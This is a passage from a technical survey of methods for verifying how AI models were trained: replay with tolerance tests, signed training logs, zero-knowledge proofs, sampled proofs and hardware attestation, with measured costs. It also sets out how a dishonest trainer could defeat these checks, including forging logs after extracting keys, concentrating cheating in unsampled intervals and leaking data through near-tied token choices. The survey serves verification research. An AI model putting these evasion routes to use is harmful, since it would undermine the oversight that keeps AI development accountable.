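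Developers seem willing to make training repeatable anyway. *DASH* describes repeatability as increasingly standard in industry, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. On a smaller scale, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

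If the verifier can repeat the computation exactly, it can simply compare a hash of its result with the prover's, and any mismatch means that something was wrong. But exact repetition normally requires the same chip model and software that the prover used. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a way around this, in which the prover records how its GPU rounded and an auditor with a different GPU rounds the same way. *OVIG* estimates that this takes 4.75 times as much extra computing as its own method and about 1,150 times as much storage and data transfer. Most later systems either require matching hardware or don't require exact matches.

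### Accepting small differences

A tolerance lets the verifier use whatever chips it has, but it also lets a cheater hide small changes. The simplest test measures the overall distance between the replayed weights and the recorded ones, much as proof-of-learning did. Differences build up over a long replay even when the developer is honest, so the permitted distance has to grow with the length of the replay.

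*OVIG* compares gradients instead. A gradient lists, for each weight, the change that would reduce the model's error. The verifier computes one gradient from its own final weights and another from the prover's, using the same batch, and compares the whole spread of differences between them with limits measured beforehand in honest replays on different GPUs. The spread is more likely than a single distance to reveal a large change to a few weights.

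To compare the tests, an attacker who knew the rules added as much of a malicious gradient to each update as the test would allow. The aim was to flip a language model's answers on 100 chosen inputs:

| Steps per replay | Attack success against a distance test | Attack success against the gradient test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

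On an image model, the distance test failed 60% of the time even with single steps. The gradient test's zeros are encouraging, but they come from one family of attacks, and nobody has proved that the limits hold in general. *OVIG* also does not consider attacks on the optimizer state.

The limits can also be too strict. When the system applied limits from one dataset to another, it rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. At that rate, an honest prover with 25 audited intervals would fail at least one about a quarter of the time. Most other transfers produced far fewer false alarms, or none.

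### How much the prover has to store

A snapshot of a model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 810 GB. Saving a snapshot at each of a hundred steps takes 81 TB, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider modest for a large cluster. Saving one at each of a million steps would take 810 PB.

That figure counts only the weights. If the optimizer keeps two running averages per weight at four bytes each, a full state is about 4 TB, and a million states take 4 million TB. The earlier comparison of methods, in which 10,000 checks of single steps cost 1% as much as the run, relied on the unstated assumption that the prover had all million states.

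Saving fewer checkpoints makes each check longer. Let $N$ be the number of steps, $s$ the steps between checkpoints, $S$ the size of one state and $b$ the share of the run's cost that goes on replay. The total storage is $M = NS/s$, and the budget buys $n = bN/s$ intervals. By the sampling rule, clean results rule out a share of bad intervals $f \approx 3/n$. Multiplying gives

$$f \times M \approx \frac{3S}{b}$$

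The number of steps and the spacing have both dropped out. With 4 TB states and a 1% budget, the right-hand side is about 1,200 TB. To rule out cheating in 1% of the intervals, the prover has to store about 120,000 TB. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps it stores only 4,000 TB, but the budget then covers ten intervals, and ten clean intervals leave room for cheating in about a quarter of them. (Cheating spread thinly over the whole run would be easy to catch, since almost every interval would contain some. A sensible cheater concentrates it.)

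If the run can be repeated exactly, the prover can commit to every state but store only every thousandth, and rebuild the others on request. AFTUNE, the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, has a mode that works like this. Rebuilding a state takes about 500 training steps on average, so to answer 300 challenges the prover would have to re-run about 150,000 steps, or 15% of a million-step run.

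It is better to issue the challenges during training, so that the prover can delete what the verifier did not pick. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping only the last 100 steps or so. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) draws challenges after each pass through the data, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17, though on models with at most 500,000 weights. The prover must not be able to predict later draws, because if it knows that there will be twenty challenges, for example, it can cheat freely after the twentieth.

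### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma take this approach furthest, deciding after every step whether to replay it. They built their system to let researchers prove which data their models had learned from, and added a public leaderboard.

A program running alongside training logs a record at each step. The record contains a short sketch of the weights before and after the step, hashes of the optimizer state before and after, and hashes of the batch. The "after" values must match the "before" values in the next record. Each record also includes a hash of the previous record and a signature made with a single-use key. A verifier can use the log to check whether particular passages of text were in the training data.

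Copying out and hashing all the weights at every step would be slow. The sketch instead multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with far fewer columns and hashes the much smaller result. Suppose the weight matrix has 4,096 columns and the sketch has 41. A change $\delta$ to one row of the weight matrix goes undetected only if $\delta Q = 0$. Any 41 rows of $Q$ are linearly independent, so an undetected change must alter at least 42 entries in that row.

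Once the record is fixed, the program derives a random number from it and replays the step in about 1% of cases. The replay uses a sealed copy of the compiled training code. The program also measures the size of this code, because a trainer could otherwise hide a secret dataset inside it. It compares the full optimizer state, the sketch of the weights, and one randomly chosen weight.

Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimizer state as well as the weights, so each such step has about a 1% chance of being detected, and the chance of detecting at least one of 300 such steps is about 95%. In tests with substituted, added and removed data, the system was almost certain to detect the changes at levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

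The mathematical guarantee is much weaker against a trainer who edits the weights directly and hides the edit from the sketch. In the example above, the edit might change only 42 weights. In a model with 2 billion weights, a replay that checks one random weight has about a 1 in 50 million chance of finding an edited one, and only 1% of steps are replayed. The practical evidence is better. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model's behavior without changing its sketch, and the sketch exposed every attempt they report.

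The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the work split across two H100 chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The verifier needs only a single processor core. Those figures come from setups in which the chips spend time waiting for each other, so some of the extra work adds no time. The protocol treats an aborted run as a failure, to stop a trainer from retrying until the random checks miss the cheating. This rule could be a problem for a run that lasts months and crashes regularly.

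### Could the trainer forge the log?

All of the replays happen on the trainer's machines. The verifier only reads the log and checks that the records are consistent with each other, so it has to trust the program that wrote them.

In the formal version of the protocol, this program would prove cryptographically that it had run correctly. Generating that proof is slow, so the working version ships an obfuscated program, scrambled to keep its user from finding the secrets inside or changing what it does. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or modify the program's code or forge its behavior.

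The program derives each signing key from the previous one, so a trainer who extracts one key can compute all the later ones and sign anything. The sketches and random challenges then don't help, because the trainer is writing them too.

There is little evidence for the assumption. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid but false log, which it had failed to do after eight hours. They didn't commission a professional audit, and they don't claim that the software is fully secure. Parts of the checker also share a Python process with the trainer's code, where the defenses are "best-effort".

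The history of the technique, known as white-box cryptography, is not encouraging either. The cited design dates from 2003, and in 2004 Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi published a method for extracting its key. A newer program may well be harder to break, but a trainer has the program and can study it indefinitely.

Making cheating tedious may be enough for a research leaderboard. But a company with a valuable training run to hide could have a team work on cheating for months, and a state could do much more.

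### Comparing OVIG and AFTUNE

Both of these systems check fine-tuning by an outside provider, but they put their trust in different places.

| | *OVIG* | AFTUNE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who replays | A committee, most of whose members must be honest | A protected area inside the provider's processors |
| Unit of replay | Up to 2,000 whole steps in the recommended setup | 2–4 layers over 4–16 steps, for language models |
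| Largest language model | 4 billion weights, of which the cost test trained 25 million | 14 billion weights, with full fine-tuning |
| Added cost | 14.3%, including replay of 5% of the run | 11–36% for recording alone |
| Storage | About 50 GB for a million steps | 179–304 GB per 2,048 examples, for the largest model |
| Who sees the model | The whole committee | Only the provider |

The cost figures measure different things. The 14.3% for *OVIG* covers the replays by a five-member committee but not the calibration of its limits, while AFTUNE's range covers the slowdown in training but not the checks. AFTUNE's checks run slowly, on ordinary processors. For the 14-billion-weight model, checking one block of four layers and sixteen steps took 122 seconds, almost as long as the GPUs needed to train on all 2,048 examples. But several blocks can be checked in parallel without using any GPUs.

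AFTUNE needs so much storage because it saves intermediate results between groups of layers at every step. At the setting that uses the least storage, a day of training the 14-billion-weight model would produce about 120 TB. Saving these results means the protected area never has to hold the whole model, which would not fit.

The 50 GB for *OVIG* is small by comparison, mainly because the test trained few weights and used an optimizer with no running averages to save. Training all 4 billion weights would raise the figure to about 8 TB.

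Neither system is good at catching a brief violation. With intervals of 2,000 steps, a million-step run has 500 intervals, and *OVIG* checks 25 of them. A provider that cheats in one interval has a 95% chance of not being caught. To deter cheating, the protocol requires the provider to pay a deposit, which it loses if any check fails. In the example, a deposit of $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but two governments would have trouble agreeing on how large a deposit would make it unprofitable for them.

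Checking 5% of the blocks would give AFTUNE a 99% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the steps. If the provider changed a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half the blocks would catch it only 50–75% of the time, depending on the block size.

AFTUNE also relies on a tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* found that for training, harmful changes to the weights were far larger than rounding differences. In bfloat16 inference, the two could be about the same size, so the paper recommends at least 32-bit precision for inference.

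### Whose machines run the replay

To replay part of a run on its own machines, the verifier needs a checkpoint, which is a working copy of the model, so a single challenge reveals all the weights. *OVIG* and Xia and colleagues allow this, which is reasonable when the client will own the model anyway. Choi and colleagues also give the verifier the full record, but note that a practical version must protect the prover's secrets. Opening a few layers at a time, as AFTUNE does, would reveal less per challenge, but random challenges would eventually reveal every layer.

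Replaying on the prover's machines means the prover doesn't have to hand over the model, but the verifier needs a reason to trust the result. AFTUNE requires the verifier to trust the maker of the processor, and Training Witnesses requires it to trust that nobody has broken the obfuscated program. A client choosing between cloud providers might accept either assumption, but two rival states probably would not, which is why some proposals put the replay in an isolated room that both sides control.

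Exactly replaying part of a training run normally requires the same model of chip the prover used, but a verifier that trusts only processors from its own country may not want to use that chip. It can instead accept results that match within a tolerance, which leaves room for cheating, or emulate the prover's chips in software. Xia and colleagues mention Hawkeye, a 2026 system that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. However, software emulation is generally far too slow to check more than a small sample.

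Even a perfect replay on trusted machines shows only that the record is self-consistent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a trainer that makes all the commitments can prepare a consistent record of a run the cluster never performed, while the chips do something else. They want an independent recorder, such as a device on the network cables, to capture the traffic between chips as it happens.

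## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Re-running part of a training run requires either giving the verifier a copy of the model or trusting the machine that does the re-run. A zero-knowledge proof requires neither. The prover does the computation on its own hardware and sends a short proof that the result is correct, which the verifier can check without seeing the weights or the data. But producing the proof takes far more computing than the original computation.

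### How a computation becomes a proof

Proof systems use a finite field, for example the whole numbers from 0 to 1,008, with arithmetic that wraps around at the prime 1,009, so that 1,010 becomes 1. (Real systems use much larger primes, with 31 to about 256 binary digits.) The prover has to rewrite every operation in the model as equations over such numbers, called constraints. Take this matrix product:

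$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The equation $AB = C$ gives four constraints, one for each entry of $C$, such as 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The verifier could check them directly if it had $A$ and $B$, but the prover keeps those secret.

Now number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and write each matrix as a formula that gives the correct entry at each position:

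$$A(x,k)=1+2x+k,\quad B(k,y)=5+2k+y,\quad C(x,y)=19+24x+3y+4xy$$

The formulas also have values at positions outside the matrix, such as row 3, and this lets a single random test cover all the entries at once. If $C$ really is the product, then $C(x,y)=A(x,0)B(0,y)+A(x,1)B(1,y)$ for every $x$ and $y$. The check goes like this:

1. The prover commits to the three matrices.
2. The verifier picks a random position, say $x=3$ and $y=5$, where $C(3,5)=166$.
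3. The prover sends the polynomial $g(k)=A(3,k)\,B(k,5)=70+24k+2k^2$.
4. The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)=70+96=166$. It then picks a random $k$, say 4, and computes $g(4)=198$.
5. The prover opens its commitments to show that $A(3,4)=11$ and $B(4,5)=18$, and the verifier checks that 11×18 = 198.

This is the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the prover had changed the 50 in $C$ to 51. Then $C(3,5)$ would be 181, and the prover would need a false $g$ to match it. A false $g$ can agree with the true one at no more than two values of $k$, so it would pass the last check at most 2 times in 1,009. With a 256-bit prime instead of 1,009, the chance is negligible.

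The protocol saves no work for matrices this small. But for two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying them again takes 69 billion multiplications, while sumcheck takes 12 short rounds, because each round halves the number of terms left in the sum. Real systems also use random numbers to mask the values the prover sends, since 11 and 18 would otherwise reveal a little about $A$ and $B$.

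An ordinary Merkle tree can't open a commitment at a position outside the matrix, such as row 3, so proof systems use special commitments of two main types. Elliptic-curve commitments combine the data into a weighted sum of points on a curve. Hash-based commitments extend the data with an error-correcting code, then build a Merkle tree over the result.

Some functions in a language model, such as exponentials and square roots, are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. The prover handles these with a lookup, which proves that every input-output pair the prover used appears in a public table. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a table of that length covers any function of one such number.

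### Why proving is slow

Xia and colleagues give four reasons, one of which is arithmetic. AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but a single 256-bit multiplication takes many smaller integer operations. Until very recently, provers didn't use the parts of the chip that make AI fast.

The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, including the gradients. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

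The prover must also commit to all these values. Committing and proving took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor for a polynomial with 268 million coefficients, which is a small part of such a proof.

Data that doesn't fit on the chip has to be moved on and off it. In Xia and colleagues' measurements, this took at most 8% of the proving time, so running out of memory was the bigger problem. Proving a fine-tuning step for 13 billion weights needed more memory than a 40 GB card has, but took 327 seconds on an 80 GB card.

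Specialized chips may help less than their makers' figures suggest, because no single operation takes up most of the proving time in every system. One project made sumcheck about 8 times faster, but the whole proof became only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Longer inputs do spread some of the proving time over more tokens. In the fine-tuning tests, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048.

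### Measured costs

The systems that come closest to proving the training of a language model prove either a single pass through the model or a step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on. zkLLM (2024) proves a pass. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves fine-tuning steps, as do Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, whose system is called VFT. Xia and colleagues collected these figures from the developers' reports:

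| System | What it proves | Weights | Proving time | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 s | One A100, 40 GB |
| *VeriLoRA* | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s | One A100, 80 GB |
| VFT | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 s | Two to four 80 GB GPUs |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s | One A100, 40 GB |

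These times may be optimistic. Xia and colleagues ran a reworked version of zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights and found that a full pass would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice the time its developers reported for 13 billion weights. They also measured a slowdown for VeriLoRA at least five times what its developers report. VFT looks much faster, but its slowdown can't be calculated without a model size. Akgül and colleagues also had to approximate some of the arithmetic, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2–3%.

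None of these systems proves ordinary training, in which every weight changes. A 2024 system called Kaizen does, but for an image network with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* cites Kaizen's proving time as 882 seconds per step, so proving a thousand steps would take about ten days.

The overhead of proving large-scale training has only been estimated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues of about 500,000 times the cost of training. At that rate, proving every step of a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. At 1,000 times, it would still cost $100 billion.

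*zkLLMPoT* avoids this cost because it proves only a finished model's score. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't tune the model to them. The score can be the model's prediction error, a performance gap between two groups, or a sign that the model has memorized a passage.

This would suit a rule that caps models' scores on a test, except that a trainer could commit to a weaker model than the one it really uses. The 131 seconds is the sum of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, not the time for a complete proof. Committing to the weights takes about another half hour for a model with 13 billion weights, but it only has to be done once per model.

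### Proving only samples of a run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving small random parts of a frontier training run. They estimate the costs for Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion weights, assuming a training budget of $100 million.

Before training, the trainer writes a machine-readable specification of one training step, including the layers, the number formats, the order of additions, the communication between chips and the random seeds. The trainer then publishes one hash that covers this specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The checking program is generic and reads the specification as a hidden input, so the specification stays private. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training normally don't hide the training procedure, because the public checking program contains it.

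The auditor next picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the trainer has to run one training step on them and prove that it did so. This ties the specification to a computation the trainer can perform.

During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain. A separate device on the network cables hashes the traffic between machines, so that the record doesn't depend only on what the trainer chose to hash.

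The auditor has already committed to a secret random seed and reveals it once the chain is final. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries to check. If the trainer keeps only the last hundred or so steps, each stretch of the run needs its own seed and deadline for answers.

To answer a challenge, the trainer reloads the stored weights, repeats the relevant operations on its GPUs and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. The program checks that the sampled values match the published hashes and recomputes only the sampled entries.

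For example, one matrix product in the 405-billion-weight model has about 34 million output entries, and each is a sum of 16,384 products. At about 90 constraints per multiplication and addition, proving every entry would take about 50 trillion constraints. The program instead checks 4,605 random entries, which is about 7,300 times less work. If 1% or more of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be at most about $10^{-20}$.

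The trainer can also commit in advance to a limit, such as a maximum number of operations. Each step's proof then includes a running total that must stay below that limit. Random checks of the inputs should catch hidden extra computing fairly easily. If the trainer used twice as much data as it declared, seven checks would reveal this with 99% probability. If it used 10% more than declared, reaching the same probability would take 49 checks.

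### What the samples would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest this mix of checks for a run of 100,000 steps:

| What the trainer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of each | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A whole step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

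The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. Ten whole-step proofs are too few to rule out much cheating, so most of the assurance has to come from the cheap checks. If the trainer might cheat on any part of the procedure, the paper's worst case requires 500 to 1,000 whole-step challenges, which would cost $7–14 million.

The estimate for a whole step also seems too low, because it assumes a slice of 2,048 tokens, while a step at this scale processes millions. Each entry of the weight gradient is a sum over all those tokens, so checking one entry would take thousands of times as many operations, unless the trainer also commits to partial sums and the auditor samples those.

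The trainer's own overhead is separate and is estimated at 2–10%. The largest part, up to 8.2%, is the slowdown from making the run exactly repeatable, which was measured only on a much smaller model. Hashing is assumed to add 0.5–1.5%, but this requires an optimized routine, and the figure for a simpler one is 1.6–3.3%. The hashing has not yet been tested on a realistic training run. Storage adds less than 0.1%.

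The proving estimates are projections too. They assume that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, which the paper says may be optimistic, and that a multiplication and an addition together take 90 constraints, though the number could be between 50 and 150. The paper describes its overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the 500,000-fold estimate, but that compares the trainer's work to prepare for samples with the work of proving everything.

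The design covers only dense pre-training, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. It does not yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network
- reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data
- runs spread over several data centers
- traffic between chips inside one machine, which the network device can't see.

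Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that frontier models increasingly depend on mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning. They know of no zero-knowledge proof of a language model's backward pass (the part of a training step that computes the gradients) in the GPU's own arithmetic. They aim to demonstrate their protocol first on a model with a million weights, and would have to redesign it if that demonstration failed.

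Hardware errors are another difficulty. A run of this size would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without signaling a fault. One such error could make an honest trainer fail a check, so a dishonest trainer that failed could blame the hardware.

### Does sampling make slow proofs affordable?

The same idea works better for inference, which consists of billions of small pieces. Suppose a data center has promised to do only inference, and a proof takes a million times as much computing as generating the token it covers. If the operator uses 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it can prove one token in every billion. The verifier picks those tokens at random after the operator has committed to all its outputs. An operator that falsifies three billion tokens then has a 95% chance of failing at least one check.

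Falsified tokens could carry data for a secret training run. At two or three bytes each, three billion of them carry less than 10 GB. One full set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights takes about 1,000 GB, even at one byte per weight. So a proof a million times slower than the original work may be fast enough.

One objection is that each token depends on all the text before it. If the proof has to cover a context of 10,000 tokens, it takes 10,000 times as much computation, and the same budget allows only one proof per ten trillion tokens.

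But the proof may not need to cover the whole context. When a model generates text, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. The operator can publish hashes of these results, and a proof of the newest step can take the keys and values as inputs. A verifier can separately challenge the step that produced them.

This brings the cost back down but lets more data leak. Each step now outputs new keys and values as well as a token, perhaps 30 kB in all, and a false step could hide data anywhere in that output. If the keys and values can leave the machine, three billion false steps could carry 90,000 GB, enough for 90 sets of those gradients. That is still few compared with the many thousands of updates in a training run, but it is no longer negligible, and compression would fit more gradients into the same space.

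Rounding can also let an operator leak data. If the proof covers a slightly simplified copy of the model, the copy will sometimes rank a different token first than the real model does when two are nearly tied. A verifier that tolerates such differences lets the operator encode data by choosing between the nearly tied tokens. At 0.3 bits per token, a billion tokens would carry about 38 MB, and no amount of sampling would reveal the leak.

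Sampling whole training steps doesn't help enough, because a small budget covers only a few proofs. Older systems such as VeriML took this approach, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose sampling inside the steps, so that each proof requires much less computation, but the prover must hash intermediate values throughout the run.

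### What the verifier still has to trust

A proof shows that some hidden numbers satisfy the constraints. If the programmers left out a constraint, a false claim can pass. In the matrix example, if the programmer forgot to connect $B$ to its commitment, the prover could use any $B$ that gave the desired $C$. Xia and colleagues found such a gap in their reworked zkLLM code, where a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. These mistakes are easy to miss because proofs of true claims still pass. However, both sides can review the checking program themselves, which is much harder with a chip.

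The constraints may also describe a different computation from the one the GPUs performed. Sumcheck needs exact arithmetic, but GPUs round after each addition. Most provers therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, and prove the fixed-point computation instead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show that the GPUs performed a specific sequence of operations.

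A developer could train in a format that proofs handle well, but Xia and colleagues say it is still unknown whether that preserves accuracy. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead write the GPU's rounding rules into the proof's constraints. This prevents them from using sumcheck's shortcut, so they check matrices entry by entry. Each type of chip also needs its own set of rules.

A valid proof also can't show that the declared run was the only one. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the network device would detect if the cluster exchanged data for more steps than the trainer declared, but only over the cables it monitors. Their security analysis assumes that the device and the trainer don't collude.

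A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve commitments that zkLLM, VeriLoRA and zkLLMPoT use, because it could solve the discrete logarithm problem they depend on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use hash-based commitments, which probably resist quantum computers. In a test on a single block of a language model, Xia and colleagues found that a hash-based version took about a third less time to prove, though its proof was seven times larger. They found no hash-based prover that could handle a whole large language model.

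A dishonest prover that could break the discrete logarithm could open a commitment to values other than the ones it committed to, and so prove false claims. But breaking it would not expose the weights, because *zkLLMPoT* uses Pedersen commitments, which, with proper randomization, reveal nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power.

None of the proof systems described here uses lattice cryptography, another family of methods meant to resist quantum computers, though Xia and colleagues list it as an emerging option.

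A government or company could also find a weakness in the elliptic curves or hash functions that these proofs rely on and keep it secret. A verifier in Beijing would have to consider that an American prover might know of one.

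## Chips that attest to their own work

Zero-knowledge proofs are slow largely because they spare the verifier from trusting any hardware. A verifier who is willing to trust the chips that do the training can instead have them sign a statement about the program they ran, and checking a signature takes almost no time. Many AI servers already have this feature. But the verifier then depends on the chips' manufacturers, and on nobody having tampered with the chips since they were made.

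### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the computer's own operator can't read or alter. The processor encrypts the memory there with keys the operating system never gets, and detects tampering with the contents. Cloud providers sell this as confidential computing, mostly to customers who don't want the provider to see their data. On an AI server, a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). NVIDIA's recent GPUs extend the protection to their own memory and to the links between chips.

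Isolation keeps outsiders from seeing which program a chip is running, and attestation gives them evidence of which one it is. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code, called a measurement, and signs the hash with a private key. A certificate from the chip's maker shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

Suppose an auditor has reviewed a lab's training program and wants to know whether the lab's server is running that version.

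1. The auditor sends a random number, which the signed report must include. This stops the lab from reusing an old report.
2. The server starts a virtual machine containing the program, and a software module from Intel hashes it.
3. The CPU puts the hash and the random number into a report. A separate protected program checks this report and signs it with a key that Intel has certified, as Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, explain.
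4. The GPU signs a report on its own identity and configuration. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, its signing key goes into the chip during manufacture and never leaves it.
5. A checking service run by NVIDIA compares the evidence with a list of known good values.
6. The auditor compares the program's hash with the hash of the version it reviewed. If everything matches, a key server can release the keys that decrypt the model, which until then NVIDIA keeps encrypted.

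The evidence about the training program comes from the CPU, and the GPU's report covers only the GPU. The auditor therefore has to trust both chip makers, among others:

| Who must be honest and competent | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Intel | Its module hashes the code incorrectly, or a signing key leaks |
| NVIDIA | A GPU's key leaks, or the checking service approves altered firmware |
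| The factories | Somebody changes the design or keeps copies of the keys |
| Whoever reviews the training program | The reviewer misses a hidden way to load extra data |
| Whoever runs the key server | It releases keys to a machine that failed the check |
| Whoever controls the building | Somebody tampers with the hardware |

A measurement describes the program as it was when it loaded. To attest to a training run, the program has to hash the data and weights as it works and include those hashes in the signed report, which can then cover every step of the run.

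But Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that an attack on a program that is already running leaves the measurement unchanged. For example, an attacker who exploits a bug in a common library such as PyTorch could swap the model's weights after the program has hashed them. To address this, they use a monitor that checks where each operation writes its results. With it, requests took 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network, both far simpler than a language model.

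### How much it slows the work

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight B200 chips. NVIDIA ran a similar test on the newer B300. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the overhead when training on up to four GPUs.

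| Work | Source | Measured cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference on one chip, improved software | Asad and Grunseid | Under 1% |
| Inference on one chip, software as shipped | Asad and Grunseid | 34–39% |
| Inference on four chips | Asad and Grunseid | 1.5% |
| Inference on eight chips | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% |
| Inference on a B300 server | NVIDIA | 1.0–7.5% |
| Training on eight chips, 16-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid | 10–13% |
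| Training on eight chips, 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid | 24% |
| Training on four chips | Lee and colleagues | 8.7 times as long, on average |

Most of the slowdown on a single chip comes from the CPU's commands to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer when encrypted. In one test, each step of text generation needed about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes nearly all of this delay. In a simplified test, it reduced the time per step from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times.

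With several chips, the encrypted traffic between them matters more, because training uses the links between chips constantly. Encryption reduced the speed of these links by 10–18%, and a training step on a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. Asad and Grunseid consider this slowdown a hardware limit that better software can't remove.

The much worse result from Lee and colleagues has a similar cause. In their tests, the GPUs split their gradients into many small messages, and had to encrypt and authenticate each one. For GPT-2-XL, an old and fairly small language model, training took 41.6 times as long. Sending fewer, larger messages brought this down to about three times. The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so newer chips may account for only part of the gap. (The companies behind the low figures also have a stake in them,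 since NVIDIA sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai.)

The protection would add 10–13%, or $10–13 million, to the cost of a $100 million run. That is at or above Cankaya's 10% ceiling for verification equipment, counting the chips needed to make up for the lost time. Replaying 1% of the run would cost about $1 million but would check only that 1%. The verifier pays almost nothing for attestation. NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at startup, though a months-long run that restarts after crashes would need several.

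### Why large training runs can't rely on it yet

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions of confidential computing are typically unsuitable for large-scale training and for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

The tests by Asad and Grunseid suggest that one reason is the data a large run has to move between machines. Normally, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Confidential computing on these chips blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPUs of both machines. The encryption for each GPU also runs on a single CPU core. Transfers from CPU to GPU reached 3.5–10 GB per second, depending on the test, versus about 52 GB per second without protection. If a chip had to send 10 GB to another machine at every training step, each transfer would take one to three seconds instead of 0.2.

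Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across machines, so the 10–13% figure may not hold for a cluster. They expect a new standard, TDISP, to let network cards and GPUs exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers they used did not yet support it.

NVIDIA is making the protected area larger. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single protected area. NVIDIA describes the performance as near-native but gives no figures. The racks are in full production, but Super Protocol (2026), a vendor of confidential computing, still listed support for them as "expected" in October. A cluster of 100,000 chips would fill almost 1,400 of these racks, and a training run would have to exchange data among them at every step.

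The verifier also has to know that all the signed reports describe the same system. Unless something ties the parts together, a prover could pass along a genuine report from a different machine. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, list this as an open problem in a talk on attesting whole racks, along with inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

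A single compromised machine could make the evidence for a whole training run unreliable. Often during training, each group of chips computes an update from its own share of the data, and the system averages the updates. If one group secretly trains on forbidden data, every other group can still truthfully attest that it ran the approved program on the numbers it received.

### When the prover owns the building

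Confidential computing usually protects a customer from the company that runs the servers. In verification, that company is often the prover, and it can open the servers in private. Researchers with physical access to servers have broken protections of this kind. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats their system must withstand, and Asad and Grunseid measured speed but not security.

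A prover that extracts a signing key can produce valid reports for work that no chip did. Checking more reports doesn't help, because the forged ones pass too, whereas replaying more work on the verifier's own machines would help. A prover with attested chips can also practice its attacks, since, as Cankaya notes, attackers can secretly test methods on a replica and use only those that work reliably.

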